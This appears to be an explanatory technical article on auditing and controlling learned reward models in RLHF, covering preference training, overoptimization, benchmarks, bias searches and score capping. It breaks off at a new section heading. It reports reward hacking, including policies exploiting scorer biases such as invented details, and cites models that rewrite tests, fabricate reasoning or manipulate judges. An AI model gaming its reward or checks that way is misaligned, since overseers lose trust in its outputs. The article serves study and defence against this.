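# Overseeing learned reward models that have no written standards: methods of control and their limits

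## How a learned reward model scores answers without written rules

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers people are more likely to prefer. Chatbot developers use reward models because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can compare two replies and pick one. The developers collect many thousands of these picks, train a network to predict them, and use its scores to guide the training of the language model that writes the chatbot's text. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In some versions, an AI system picks the replies instead of people, but the mathematics is the same.

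A learned reward model ranks answers by standards that are encoded in its parameters and not written down anywhere. These parameters are adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and nobody can read them as reasons for a ranking.

### From choices to scores

Much later work copies the method used to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, the text that a user sends to the model. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The team built the scorer from a language model with 6 billion parameters, removing the last layer, which normally produces the next word, and having the network output a number instead.

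A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a labeller picks a:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Suppose answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1. The difference is 1, and its sigmoid is 0.73, so the predicted preference for a is 73%. Scores of 102 and 101, or −7 and −8, give the same 73% because the formula uses only the difference. A score of 2 may go to an excellent answer on one prompt and to the better of two very bad answers on another, and the formula sets no level at which an answer is good enough.

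Training lowers the average of the following loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked a and 1.31 if the labeller picked b. Each training step raises the score of the picked answer relative to the other, and the adjustment is largest when the scores had the pair in the wrong order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the loss, so Ouyang and colleagues were free to choose the zero point. They set it so that example answers written by their labellers scored zero on average.

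OpenAI did give its labellers written instructions, which told them to put helpfulness first while producing the training data. For the final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness took priority because they were what the team really cared about. None of this text reached the reward model, whose training data held only prompts, answers and choices. A unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the output, shows any reader that a given input should have produced 12 but produced 11. A rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an answer, shows which criterion an answer failed. A reward model's score of 1.7 comes with no such explanation. Readable checks do not guarantee good behaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists models that guess the final answer, fabricate the reasoning or rewrite the tests. But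 when a unit test is wrong, somebody can find the faulty line, whereas the overseer of a reward model mostly has to infer the fault from more scores.

Labellers' choices are rough evidence of quality. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Their reward models, trained on data from four-fifths of the labellers, predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%, about as well as another labeller would. In an older project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers chose the best of four answers, where chance agreement is 25%. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and with the hired labellers 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. They also warned against evaluating a model with the labellers who supplied its training data. A good result on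 that test shows that the model fits those labellers' judgments, including quirks of the labelling process, but not whether the judgments capture what people care about.

### Many scorers fit the same choices

Even flawless labels would not determine a reward model's absolute scores, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, changes none of the model's predicted choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such shifts also leave the ideal trained language model unchanged, so they do no harm in ordinary training. They matter when someone uses the absolute scores, for example to reject answers below zero, cap extreme scores or combine several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the minimum or median of several reward models' scores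 is meaningless if each model has its own offset. To address this, the paper adds a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Scores for different kinds of answer can also be offset from each other. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If labellers compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the data don't determine whether a good poem should outscore a good program. To fix the level of the scores, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds labels for whether a single answer clears fixed thresholds. It proves that labels for two such thresholds determine both the mean and the spread of an answer's score if the scores follow a bell curve.

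Real choices also may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training then finds the scorer whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. Suppose labellers prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each by 60 to 40, and each pair appears equally often. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score, even though labellers favoured one answer in every pair. The paper also covers the case where winning and losing answers come independently from two sources, as when developers generate "good" and "bad" answers with separate models. The score is then the logarithm of how often the winners' source produces the answer divided by how often the losers' source does. Any feature more common in the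 winners' source therefore raises the score, whether that feature is quality or length. Even when choices do follow the formula, training is guaranteed to recover the true preferences only for the kinds of pair that appear in the data.

More data of the same kind does not always improve a reward model. A labeller's choice depends on what they value, how closely they looked, and what they pick by default. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice frequencies alone are not enough to separate these three influences. Training a larger network on the same choices does not resolve the ambiguity.

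Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which made 25 reward models at each of three sizes. The 25 were nearly indistinguishable on held-out comparisons, so an accuracy test on ordinary data would have passed them all. At the largest size, for summaries of Reddit posts, they averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since several of the 16 may be about equally good. It is more worrying that the other reward models rated a chosen answer significantly lower than the model that had picked it, and that this gap did not close with larger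 networks.

### How the score steers a language model

Best-of-N is the simplest use of a reward model. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model, but reinforcement learning does. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The adjusted policy then writes the next answers, and the process repeats for thousands of rounds.

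Both methods move the answers away from those of the reference model, the language model from which the policy starts. KL divergence measures how far, in nats. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's answers. For best-of-N it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000.

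In reinforcement learning, developers usually charge the policy for this distance. With x for the prompt and y for the answer, training maximises

average of r(x, y) − beta × KL(policy, reference)

The second term is the KL penalty, and beta sets its strength. The objective has an exact optimum, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

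where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Real training only approximates this policy, but the formula shows what training aims at. Take two answers that the reference model gives equally often, with scores of 2 and 1. At beta = 1 the ideal policy gives the first one 73% of the time, and at beta = 0.1 more than 99.99% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, because Z(x) absorbs it.

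The exponential applies to the reward model's mistakes in the same way. Suppose a strange answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, but the reward model wrongly scores it 5 points above all the others. At beta = 1, the ideal policy gives this answer about once in 6,700 tries, which hardly anyone would notice. At beta = 0.25, the exponential multiplies the answer's weight by about 485 million, so the ideal policy gives it almost every time.

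### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

The true reward is the quality that people care about, which nobody observes directly, and the proxy reward is the score used in its place. Reward hacking means earning a higher proxy reward by exploiting the scorer's errors, without giving a better answer. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, models wrote summaries that were too short when the scorer rewarded factual accuracy and too wordy when it rewarded general quality. Overoptimization means training past the point at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. It resembles overfitting, but Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes them by cause, since overfitting comes from training data that are too narrow and overoptimization comes from using an outside signal too much.

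In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and graded it with the second. Lambert recounts that after about 150,000 training samples, improvement on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. The two reward models shared their pretraining data, so the test may well have understated the problem.

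The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking true quality through many training runs would have required too many human labels, so the team replaced the human labellers with a "gold" scorer, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy scorers of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which rose to a peak and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

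Two curves fit the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let g and h be fitted constants, g for the early gain and h for the later loss:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (g − h × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (g − h × log d)

The first curve peaks at d = g/(2h) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second falls more gently and crosses zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000 and found that it still fit. Larger scorers had a smaller h, so they withstood more optimisation. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, so a safe distance under one method is a poor guide to what is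 safe under the other.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the scorer's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the comparisons, and a network that has learned "longer is better" keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The gold score would not decline if the scorer's errors were only well-behaved random noise. If that noise varied as much as true quality, for instance, half of every increase in score would still reflect better answers.

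Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their gold scorer is itself a reward model, so the experiment does not capture the gap between labels and what people really want. They also thought their language models were too weak to actively manipulate a scorer, and warned against extrapolating to models that could. Four years later, Wang and colleagues listed manipulation of the judge among the known kinds of reward hacking.

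The same rise and fall has since appeared in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimization at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters when the policy is trained directly on the comparisons. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles log M, so, ignoring constants, 500 times the data would support twice the KL divergence and 1.4 times the gain.

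Experiments by Aouad and colleagues, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, fit this rule closely, though they establish the slow growth better than its exact shape. For the smallest scorer, the square-root form explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M did slightly better. The experiments also used no human labels and selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, so the rule gives an overseer a rough sense of scale more than a setting for beta.

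The people responsible for such a reward model have to find out what it rewards without a written standard to check it against. They also have to limit how far extreme scores and long training push the policy toward answers that no labeller compared. When the proxy reward diverges from the true reward, they have to notice, trace the fault, and repair or replace the model. Each of these tasks requires evidence other than the model's own scores.

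## Testing what a reward model rewards before using it

A reward model is easiest to fix before any policy has trained against it. At that stage, an auditor can run it on a fixed set of prompts and answers, called the audit distribution, and compare its scores with outside evidence about the answers. Each kind of evidence covers only part of the true reward.

### Accuracy on checked answers

The most common test checks whether a reward model ranks answers in an order that people have already established. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from older RLHF projects tops out between 60% and 70% because annotators disagree so often, according to Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*. Their benchmark instead contains 2,985 prompts, each with a good and a bad answer that differ in a way people can verify, such as a working program and one with a bug. The reward model gets a prompt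 right if it scores the good answer higher, so guessing yields 50%. In the hard chat section, many of the bad answers look polished but respond to a slightly different question. ArmoRM, the leading reward model in the paper, got 96.9% on ordinary chat and 76.8% on the hard section.

Scores have since risen close to the maximum. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the top score at 94% in June 2026, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists 95.0% for INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters.

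*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from previously unpublished real conversations, and in all but one section the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the earlier version. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork V2), averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. It still led the leaderboard in March 2026 (*One Bias After Another*, 2026), and *Skill-RM* (2026) lists the same 84.1% in June.

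A reward model with a good average score can still have a serious weakness. RM-Bench, another benchmark, tests whether reward models can detect subtle changes in content without being swayed by style, as the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) explains. In its hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scores 75.3% on RewardBench 2, but *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists it at 88.9% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and 42.1% on the hard ones, which is worse than chance. The strongest model in the newer Skywork V2 series, trained on about 40 million comparisons, scores 93.5% on the hard ones. The best reward models have mostly overcome this weakness, but many developers still download the older ones.

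Accuracy is also a much better guide to how well a reward model picks among answers than to how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to tasks in maths, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results on these tasks. The researchers then trained a policy against 17 of these reward models with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average over nine tasks from 54.1 to about 60. Some of the highest-ranked reward models hardly improved it, because their developers had built them from a different language model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself. An earlier study,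 *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the policies trained against them.

Accuracy is a loose guide to reinforcement learning for several reasons. It measures how often the scorer puts a pair in the right order and ignores the size of the gap between the scores, which affects training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some scoring errors do no damage or even help the policy learn, so two equally accurate scorers can have very different effects. A benchmark is also small compared with the space that a policy explores. In the earlier example, a weak KL penalty could allow an answer with a probability of one in a million to become the policy's usual reply. RewardBench 2 contains about 7,000 answers outside its special section. Even if they all came from the reference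 model, the chance that such an answer would be among them is about 0.7%. An overseer can reasonably reject a scorer for a low benchmark score, but a high score gives little help in choosing between good candidates.

### Equally good answers

Most benchmark questions assume that one answer is best. Real prompts often have many equally good answers, and a scorer that ranks them anyway gives the policy a reason to prefer some of them. To measure this, Viswanathan and colleagues split accuracy into two quantities. Let epsilon be a tolerance, so that a gap of epsilon or less counts as a tie. For two answers a and b to the same prompt:

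discriminative ability = P( r(a) > r(b) + epsilon, given that a is better than b )

specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ epsilon, given that a and b are equally good )

One example uses the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" and scores eight names, six of champions and two of players who didn't win. The first version of the Skywork reward model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, −1.3. Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah won the men's doubles together, but Cabal got −15.4 and Farah −19.3. Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová, the women's doubles champions, got −8.2 and −1.7. The two wrong answers, Jack Sock and Martina Hingis, got −18.8 and −21.9, so Sock scored higher than Farah.

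The scorer correctly orders 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a correct name and a wrong one, which would be a good result on an ordinary accuracy test. With a tolerance of 3 points, Farah no longer clearly beats Hingis, so discriminative ability is 10 out of 12, or 83.3%. Specificity is only 25%, because 4 of the 16 pairs of equally good or equally wrong names count as ties. ArmoRM does worse on both measures, with 58.3% and 18.7% at a tolerance suited to its much smaller scale.

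These gaps matter because reinforcement learning works from differences in score. The answer "Djokovic" scores 18 points higher than "Farah", while "Farah" and "Sock" are half a point apart. If a policy started out giving "Djokovic" and "Farah" equally often, the formula for the ideal policy at beta = 1 would make "Djokovic" about 66 million times as likely as "Farah". In this case the user still gets a correct name. The risk is greater when the preferred answers share a habit, such as hedged language, because the policy can then score higher by adopting the habit without improving its answers.

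A scorer can order every unequal pair correctly and still have no specificity at all. Suppose that true quality comes in whole steps and that the scorer's errors are spread evenly, up to half a step in either direction. Viswanathan and colleagues show that for answers one step apart, with epsilon measured in steps,

discriminative ability = 1 − epsilon² / 2

specificity = epsilon × (2 − epsilon)

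At zero tolerance these are 100% and 0%. At a tolerance of a tenth of a step they are 99.5% and 19%. The average of the two is highest at two-thirds of a step, where discriminative ability has fallen to 78% and specificity has reached 89%. A single specificity figure therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the tolerance. (The paper's remedy is to group close scores into clusters.)

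The Ties section of RewardBench 2 provides 102 ready-made prompts for this test, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each with one or more right answers. Viswanathan and colleagues ran four well-known scorers on it, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt. Discriminative ability ranged from 93.3% to 99.2% and specificity from 35.4% to 45.2%. They had chosen this tolerance because the unmodified scorers mostly did best with it.

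RewardBench 2 scores Ties more leniently. It gives 60% of the weight to whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and 40% to whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. A large spread can therefore pass if the gap is larger still. Ties contributes only a sixth of the total score, and some evaluations leave it out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) dropped it because its judges had to choose a single best answer, so its results don't measure specificity.

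The test also needs someone who knows which answers are equally good. This is easy to judge for naming a colour of the rainbow but very hard for writing a condolence letter or giving career advice, where much of RLHF's value lies. The calculation on Ties also treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad, although some mistakes are worse than others.

### Changing one feature at a time

Low specificity shows that a scorer gives equal answers different scores, but it doesn't show which features cause the difference. To find out, an auditor can change one feature of an answer, hold the content fixed, and score both versions. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model whose expected accuracy is about 70%. The plain reply is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." One variant replaces "can" with "should",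 another makes the same point twice, and a third mentions other metrics the user didn't ask about. If a scorer consistently gives such variants higher scores, it is rewarding firmness, padding or apparent breadth.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, turn this into a measurement. For a feature A, they define

bias strength = average of [ r(x, answer with A) − r(x, answer without A) ]

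over many prompts and rewritten answers. A positive value by itself shows only a preference, and the preference may be a sensible one. They call it a bias if a separate judge, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, also picks the version with the feature less than half the time.

In an initial test of seven kinds of formatting on Skywork V2, only bold text raised the score over 512 varied prompts. Over 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, lists raised it as well. An audit using only the varied prompts would have missed this effect, and a policy trained mainly on how-to questions could then have learned to use lists throughout its guides.

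Length is harder to isolate, since a longer answer usually says more. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks as a separate style feature. Questions with known answers help in testing for tone and flattery. *One Bias After Another* uses sets of knowledge and reasoning questions so that it can relate each bias to accuracy. Across five reward models, including Skywork V2, it finds biases towards length, overconfidence and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. It also finds that scores depend on an answer's position and on the writing style of particular language models. A reward model can evidently rank first on RewardBench 2 and still have these problems.

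The method's main weakness is that language models write the altered versions and may change more than the auditor asked for. A test by He and colleagues measured this on 50 pairs of answers. When they told a model to remove a feature, a grader rated the edits at 7.97 out of 10 for changing that feature and little else. When the model first had to locate the words that carried the feature, the rating rose to 9.32. GPT-5-mini both wrote and graded these edits, but a second grader also found an improvement, from 8.43 to 9.19. Wang and colleagues use rewriters from three different companies and look for biases that appear with all of them, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

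Sometimes a feature can't be separated from quality. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", He and colleagues took a muddled answer that seemed to say cattle have wings and added an opening sentence saying that cattle cannot fly. The score from a small Skywork V2 model rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The paper presents this as a preference for direct answers, but the new sentence also made the answer more correct, which a good reward model should reward.

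### Searching for biases nobody has listed

Each of these tests requires the auditor to think of a feature first, which is easy for length and flattery but not for references to goblins. Viswanathan and colleagues include such references among the harmful preferences of modern reward models, and OpenAI had to investigate them in its own reward models.

Wang and colleagues used language models to propose the features. For each of 20 topics, such as conspiracy theories or Python debugging, they collected answers from several models and scored them with Skywork V2. A language model looked at the answers and scores and suggested features that high-scoring answers might share. The team measured how the scorer and the judge responded to each feature, kept the most promising candidates, asked for variations, and repeated the cycle. They didn't tell the proposing model that it was looking for biases,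 so that it wouldn't just repeat the ones in its training data.

After a round of validation with all three rewriters and a check by hand, 17 candidates remained, from 7 of the 20 topics. On fresh prompts, 10 of the 17 passed a strict significance test for both the scorer and the judge. The search also found, by luck, that Skywork V2 often prefers text with extra spaces between the words. A typo in one sampled answer led to the hypothesis that spelling errors raise the score. Spelling errors lowered it by 0.40 and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spacing raised it by 0.91. A further variation, triple spaces, raised it by 0.41, though the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

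When users asked about plausible events that never happened, Skywork V2 scored answers with specific invented details 2.52 points higher on average, but the judge picked those answers 15.6% of the time. This is more worrying than the first finding for anyone who plans to train against Skywork V2, because language models already invent details and a policy would not need any unusual behaviour to exploit the scorer.

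To see what the search misses, the team planted artificial preferences in a scorer, such as a preference for answers that open with "Sure". The proposing model often found the planted feature even when the scores were very noisy. It did best when the sampled answers were a reasonable mix of ones with and without the feature. The first round can't suggest a feature that none of the samples contain, although later variations may include it by chance. The full search also covered only one family of scorers and used synthetic prompts.

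The judge's verdict can also be disputed. One of the 17 candidates was suggesting that users distressed about a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional. The judge tended to disfavour such suggestions, at least during validation, but many people would consider them good practice. Replacing the judge with human annotators would not settle the matter, because people also disagree about such cases.

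RewardExplainer starts from single decisions instead of whole topics. Given two answers, this language model writes short explanations of why the scorer preferred one of them. He and colleagues first trained it to imitate explanations by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Then they sampled several explanations for each pair and tested each one. A rewriter added the supposed feature to the low-scoring answer and removed it from the high-scoring one, and the scorer graded both rewrites. If the first score rose and the second fell, the explanation became a positive example for further training. Explanations that failed the test became negative examples.

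On 300 new pairs, between 38% and 48% of the trained model's explanations passed in both directions, depending on the scorer and the size of the explaining model. The rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. The training helps, but more than half of the explanations still fail. Yet when a judge had to guess from an explanation which answer the scorer had preferred, it was right 82% to 92% of the time. Many explanations evidently describe a real difference between the answers that doesn't cause the difference in score, so an auditor who reads them without running the two-way test could easily fix the wrong thing.

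The team identified six suspicious preferences in 50 pairs graded by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished vocabulary, repeating the user's details back, widening the scope, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. The last two conflict, and whether either is a bias depends on the case. A stated range of uncertainty, for example, is valuable if the writer has grounds for it and misleading otherwise.

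He and colleagues then used such findings to retrain three scorers. They took human comparisons, left the preferred answer unchanged, and rewrote the rejected one to include a suspicious feature, so the scorer had to learn to mark that answer down despite the feature. As a control, they gave each scorer the same amount of ordinary comparison data. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks.

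| Scorer | Before (%) | After ordinary data (%) | After targeted data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data also produces more than half of each improvement, and the targeted examples add another 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points. On a second bias benchmark, their advantage over ordinary data grows to 5.3 and 4.4 points for the two older scorers but is only 0.3 for Skywork V2. General judging ability changes little, rising 1.7 points for FsfairX and falling 1.3 and 0.4 for the other two. Skywork V2 also becomes slightly worse at resisting sycophantic answers, dropping from 79.5% to 77.1%. The method seems useful for weaker scorers, but there is little evidence that it improves a strong one.

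### Looking inside the scorer and at its extremes

All of these methods use only the reward model's inputs and outputs. An auditor can also examine its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent that activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The hope is that each feature has a meaning people can recognise. The auditor can then look for features that raise the score and check what kind of text activates them. Two studies cited by He and colleagues find interpretable features in reward models this way. Wang and colleagues used the approach to look for undesirable features that raised Skywork V2's score. They found it less fruitful than asking language models for hypotheses, but they consider it worth pursuing.

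A sparse autoencoder could reveal a preference that nobody thought to test, but somebody still has to name each feature by looking at examples, and the name may be wrong or too broad. Any preference that the autoencoder's features don't capture stays hidden.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, search for the single tokens (words or pieces of words) that get the highest and lowest scores as complete answers to a prompt. Because a scorer's vocabulary is finite, a computer can try every token, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which answers to include. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), combines this exhaustive search with controlled training experiments and traces differences in scorers' values to the language models on which developers build them. This fits the finding by Eisenstein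 and colleagues that scorers with different pretraining runs pick different answers even after training on the same comparisons. An auditor who inspects only the preference data would miss this source of bias.

The search is complete only for one-token answers. The Llama 3 models, on which many open reward models are built, have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows some 16 billion two-token answers, and an ordinary chatbot reply has hundreds of tokens. Reinforcement learning searches this larger space for high-scoring answers. Some of the biases an auditor finds may never matter there. Triple-spaced text, for instance, is so unlike normal output that a policy might never produce enough of it to learn the habit. The policy may also reach high-scoring answers that no audit included. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) extends this problem to repairs by proving that tests on fixed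 data cannot certify that a repair has worked.

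## Capping and rescaling extreme scores

A reward model that passes an audit can still give far too high a score to answers the audit didn't cover, and training will steer the policy towards those answers. Developers therefore often cap the scores, rescale them, or pass them through a curve that flattens at the top before training the policy on them.

### Why very high scores are suspect

Preference data contain little information about how large a gap in scores should be. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that leads by 2 points should win 88% of comparisons. An answer that leads by 9 points should lose about once in 8,100 comparisons, and one that leads by 12 points about once in 163,000, so no realistic dataset is large enough to show which of these two gaps is right. The training loss for a correctly ordered pair is 0.127 at a gap of 2 points and 0.0001 at 9. Once the order is right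 by a few points, the size of the gap depends mostly on how the network happens to extrapolate.

Policy training worsens the extrapolation by moving answers away from the scorer's training data. Even a small rewording creates a token sequence that the scorer has probably never processed. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, think this helps explain why minor rewordings can change a score substantially. Training also favours the highest-scoring answers, which include a disproportionate share of overrated ones. The problem is worst when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge overestimates are not especially rare.

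High scores can also destabilise the training algorithm. PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward an unfinished answer will earn. If an answer earns more than the critic predicted, PPO makes it more probable. The critic learns by squared error, so missing a score by 10 points counts a hundred times as much as missing it by 1. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that very large scores therefore make the critic's predictions unreliable and the policy's updates too aggressive. In their runs, the critic's loss was visibly steadier when the rewards had an upper limit.

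### What a ceiling guarantees

The simplest remedy is a fixed ceiling c:

capped score = min(r, c)

Scores below c stay the same, and the policy gains nothing by pushing a score above it. A ceiling also limits how common any answer can become. Suppose all the scores for a prompt lie between m and c. In the formula for the ideal policy, the exponential multiplies an answer's reference probability by at most exp(c/beta). The normalising term Z(x) is the average of exp(r/beta) over the reference model's answers, so it is at least exp(m/beta). Dividing one by the other gives

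policy(y | x) ≤ reference(y | x) × exp((c − m)/beta)

Taking logarithms and averaging over the policy's answers shows that the KL divergence is at most (c − m)/beta. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit of the same order for scores between 0 and B.

The formula uses both a lowest and a highest score, but a ceiling sets only the highest. Z(x) is also at least exp(a/beta), where a is the average score of the reference model's answers to the prompt. The guarantee therefore holds with a in place of m, and an overseer can estimate a by sampling a few dozen answers.

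To see how much protection this gives, suppose the reference model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt. Ordinary answers have a total probability of 0.899 and a score and true value of 1. Good answers have a probability of 0.10 and a score and true value of 3. An exploit, such as a string of impressive nonsense, has a probability of 0.001 and a true value of 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 10. The table shows the ideal policy under several treatments. The sigmoid rows replace each score r with sigmoid(r − 1).

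| Treatment of scores | beta | Ordinary (%) | Good (%) | Exploit (%) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no training | – | 89.9 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 1.20 |
| None | 1 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 83.2 | 0.32 |
| Ceiling of 5 | 1 | 53.1 | 43.7 | 3.2 | 1.84 |
| Ceiling of 3 | 1 | 54.6 | 44.9 | 0.4 | 1.89 |
| Ceiling of 2 | 1 | 76.6 | 23.2 | 0.2 | 1.46 |
| Ceiling of 3 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 2.97 |
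| Sigmoid | 0.1 | 16.2 | 81.1 | 2.7 | 2.60 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 79.4 | 0.62 |

Training without a cap makes the answers much worse than not training at all. With a ceiling of 3 at beta = 1, the exploit is guaranteed to become at most exp(2), or 7.4, times as common, and it actually becomes 4.5 times as common. A ceiling of 2 is safer but gives the good answers less of an advantage over the ordinary ones.

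In the rows at beta = 0.02, the outcome depends heavily on where the scores flatten. A ceiling of 3 gives the exploit the same score as a good answer, so good answers stay 100 times as common as the exploit at any beta. The sigmoid gives good answers 0.881 and the exploit 0.9999. Dividing even this small gap of 0.119 by 0.02 and taking the exponential makes the exploit 385 times as common relative to good answers as it was at the start. A cap that is safe at one beta can therefore fail at a smaller one, so anyone who lowers beta needs to check the cap again.

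In practice nobody knows the right ceiling in advance. Fu and colleagues trained a small model with different ceilings, including one of 5 points, and found that lower ceilings preserved the quality of the policy's answers for longer. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. Several of their other runs went wrong once the average score passed about 6, so a ceiling somewhat below 6 would have been sensible for that reward model. But they could locate this threshold only because an outside judge was grading the answers. The threshold also doesn't carry over to other reward models, or even reliably to other prompts. Because of the arbitrary offsets between prompts, a ceiling of 5 may affect nothing on one prompt and give every decent answer the same score on another.

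A ceiling also discards real differences between good answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested capping in controlled decoding, which adjusts a language model's word choices as it writes without changing its parameters. The average score was 2.95 without steering, 3.10 with steering by raw scores and 2.96 with steering by capped scores. With a second steering method, capping raised the average slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29. These averages are proxy rewards from the same reward model that steered the writing, so a lower average doesn't prove that the answers were worse.

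### Limits that follow the running scores

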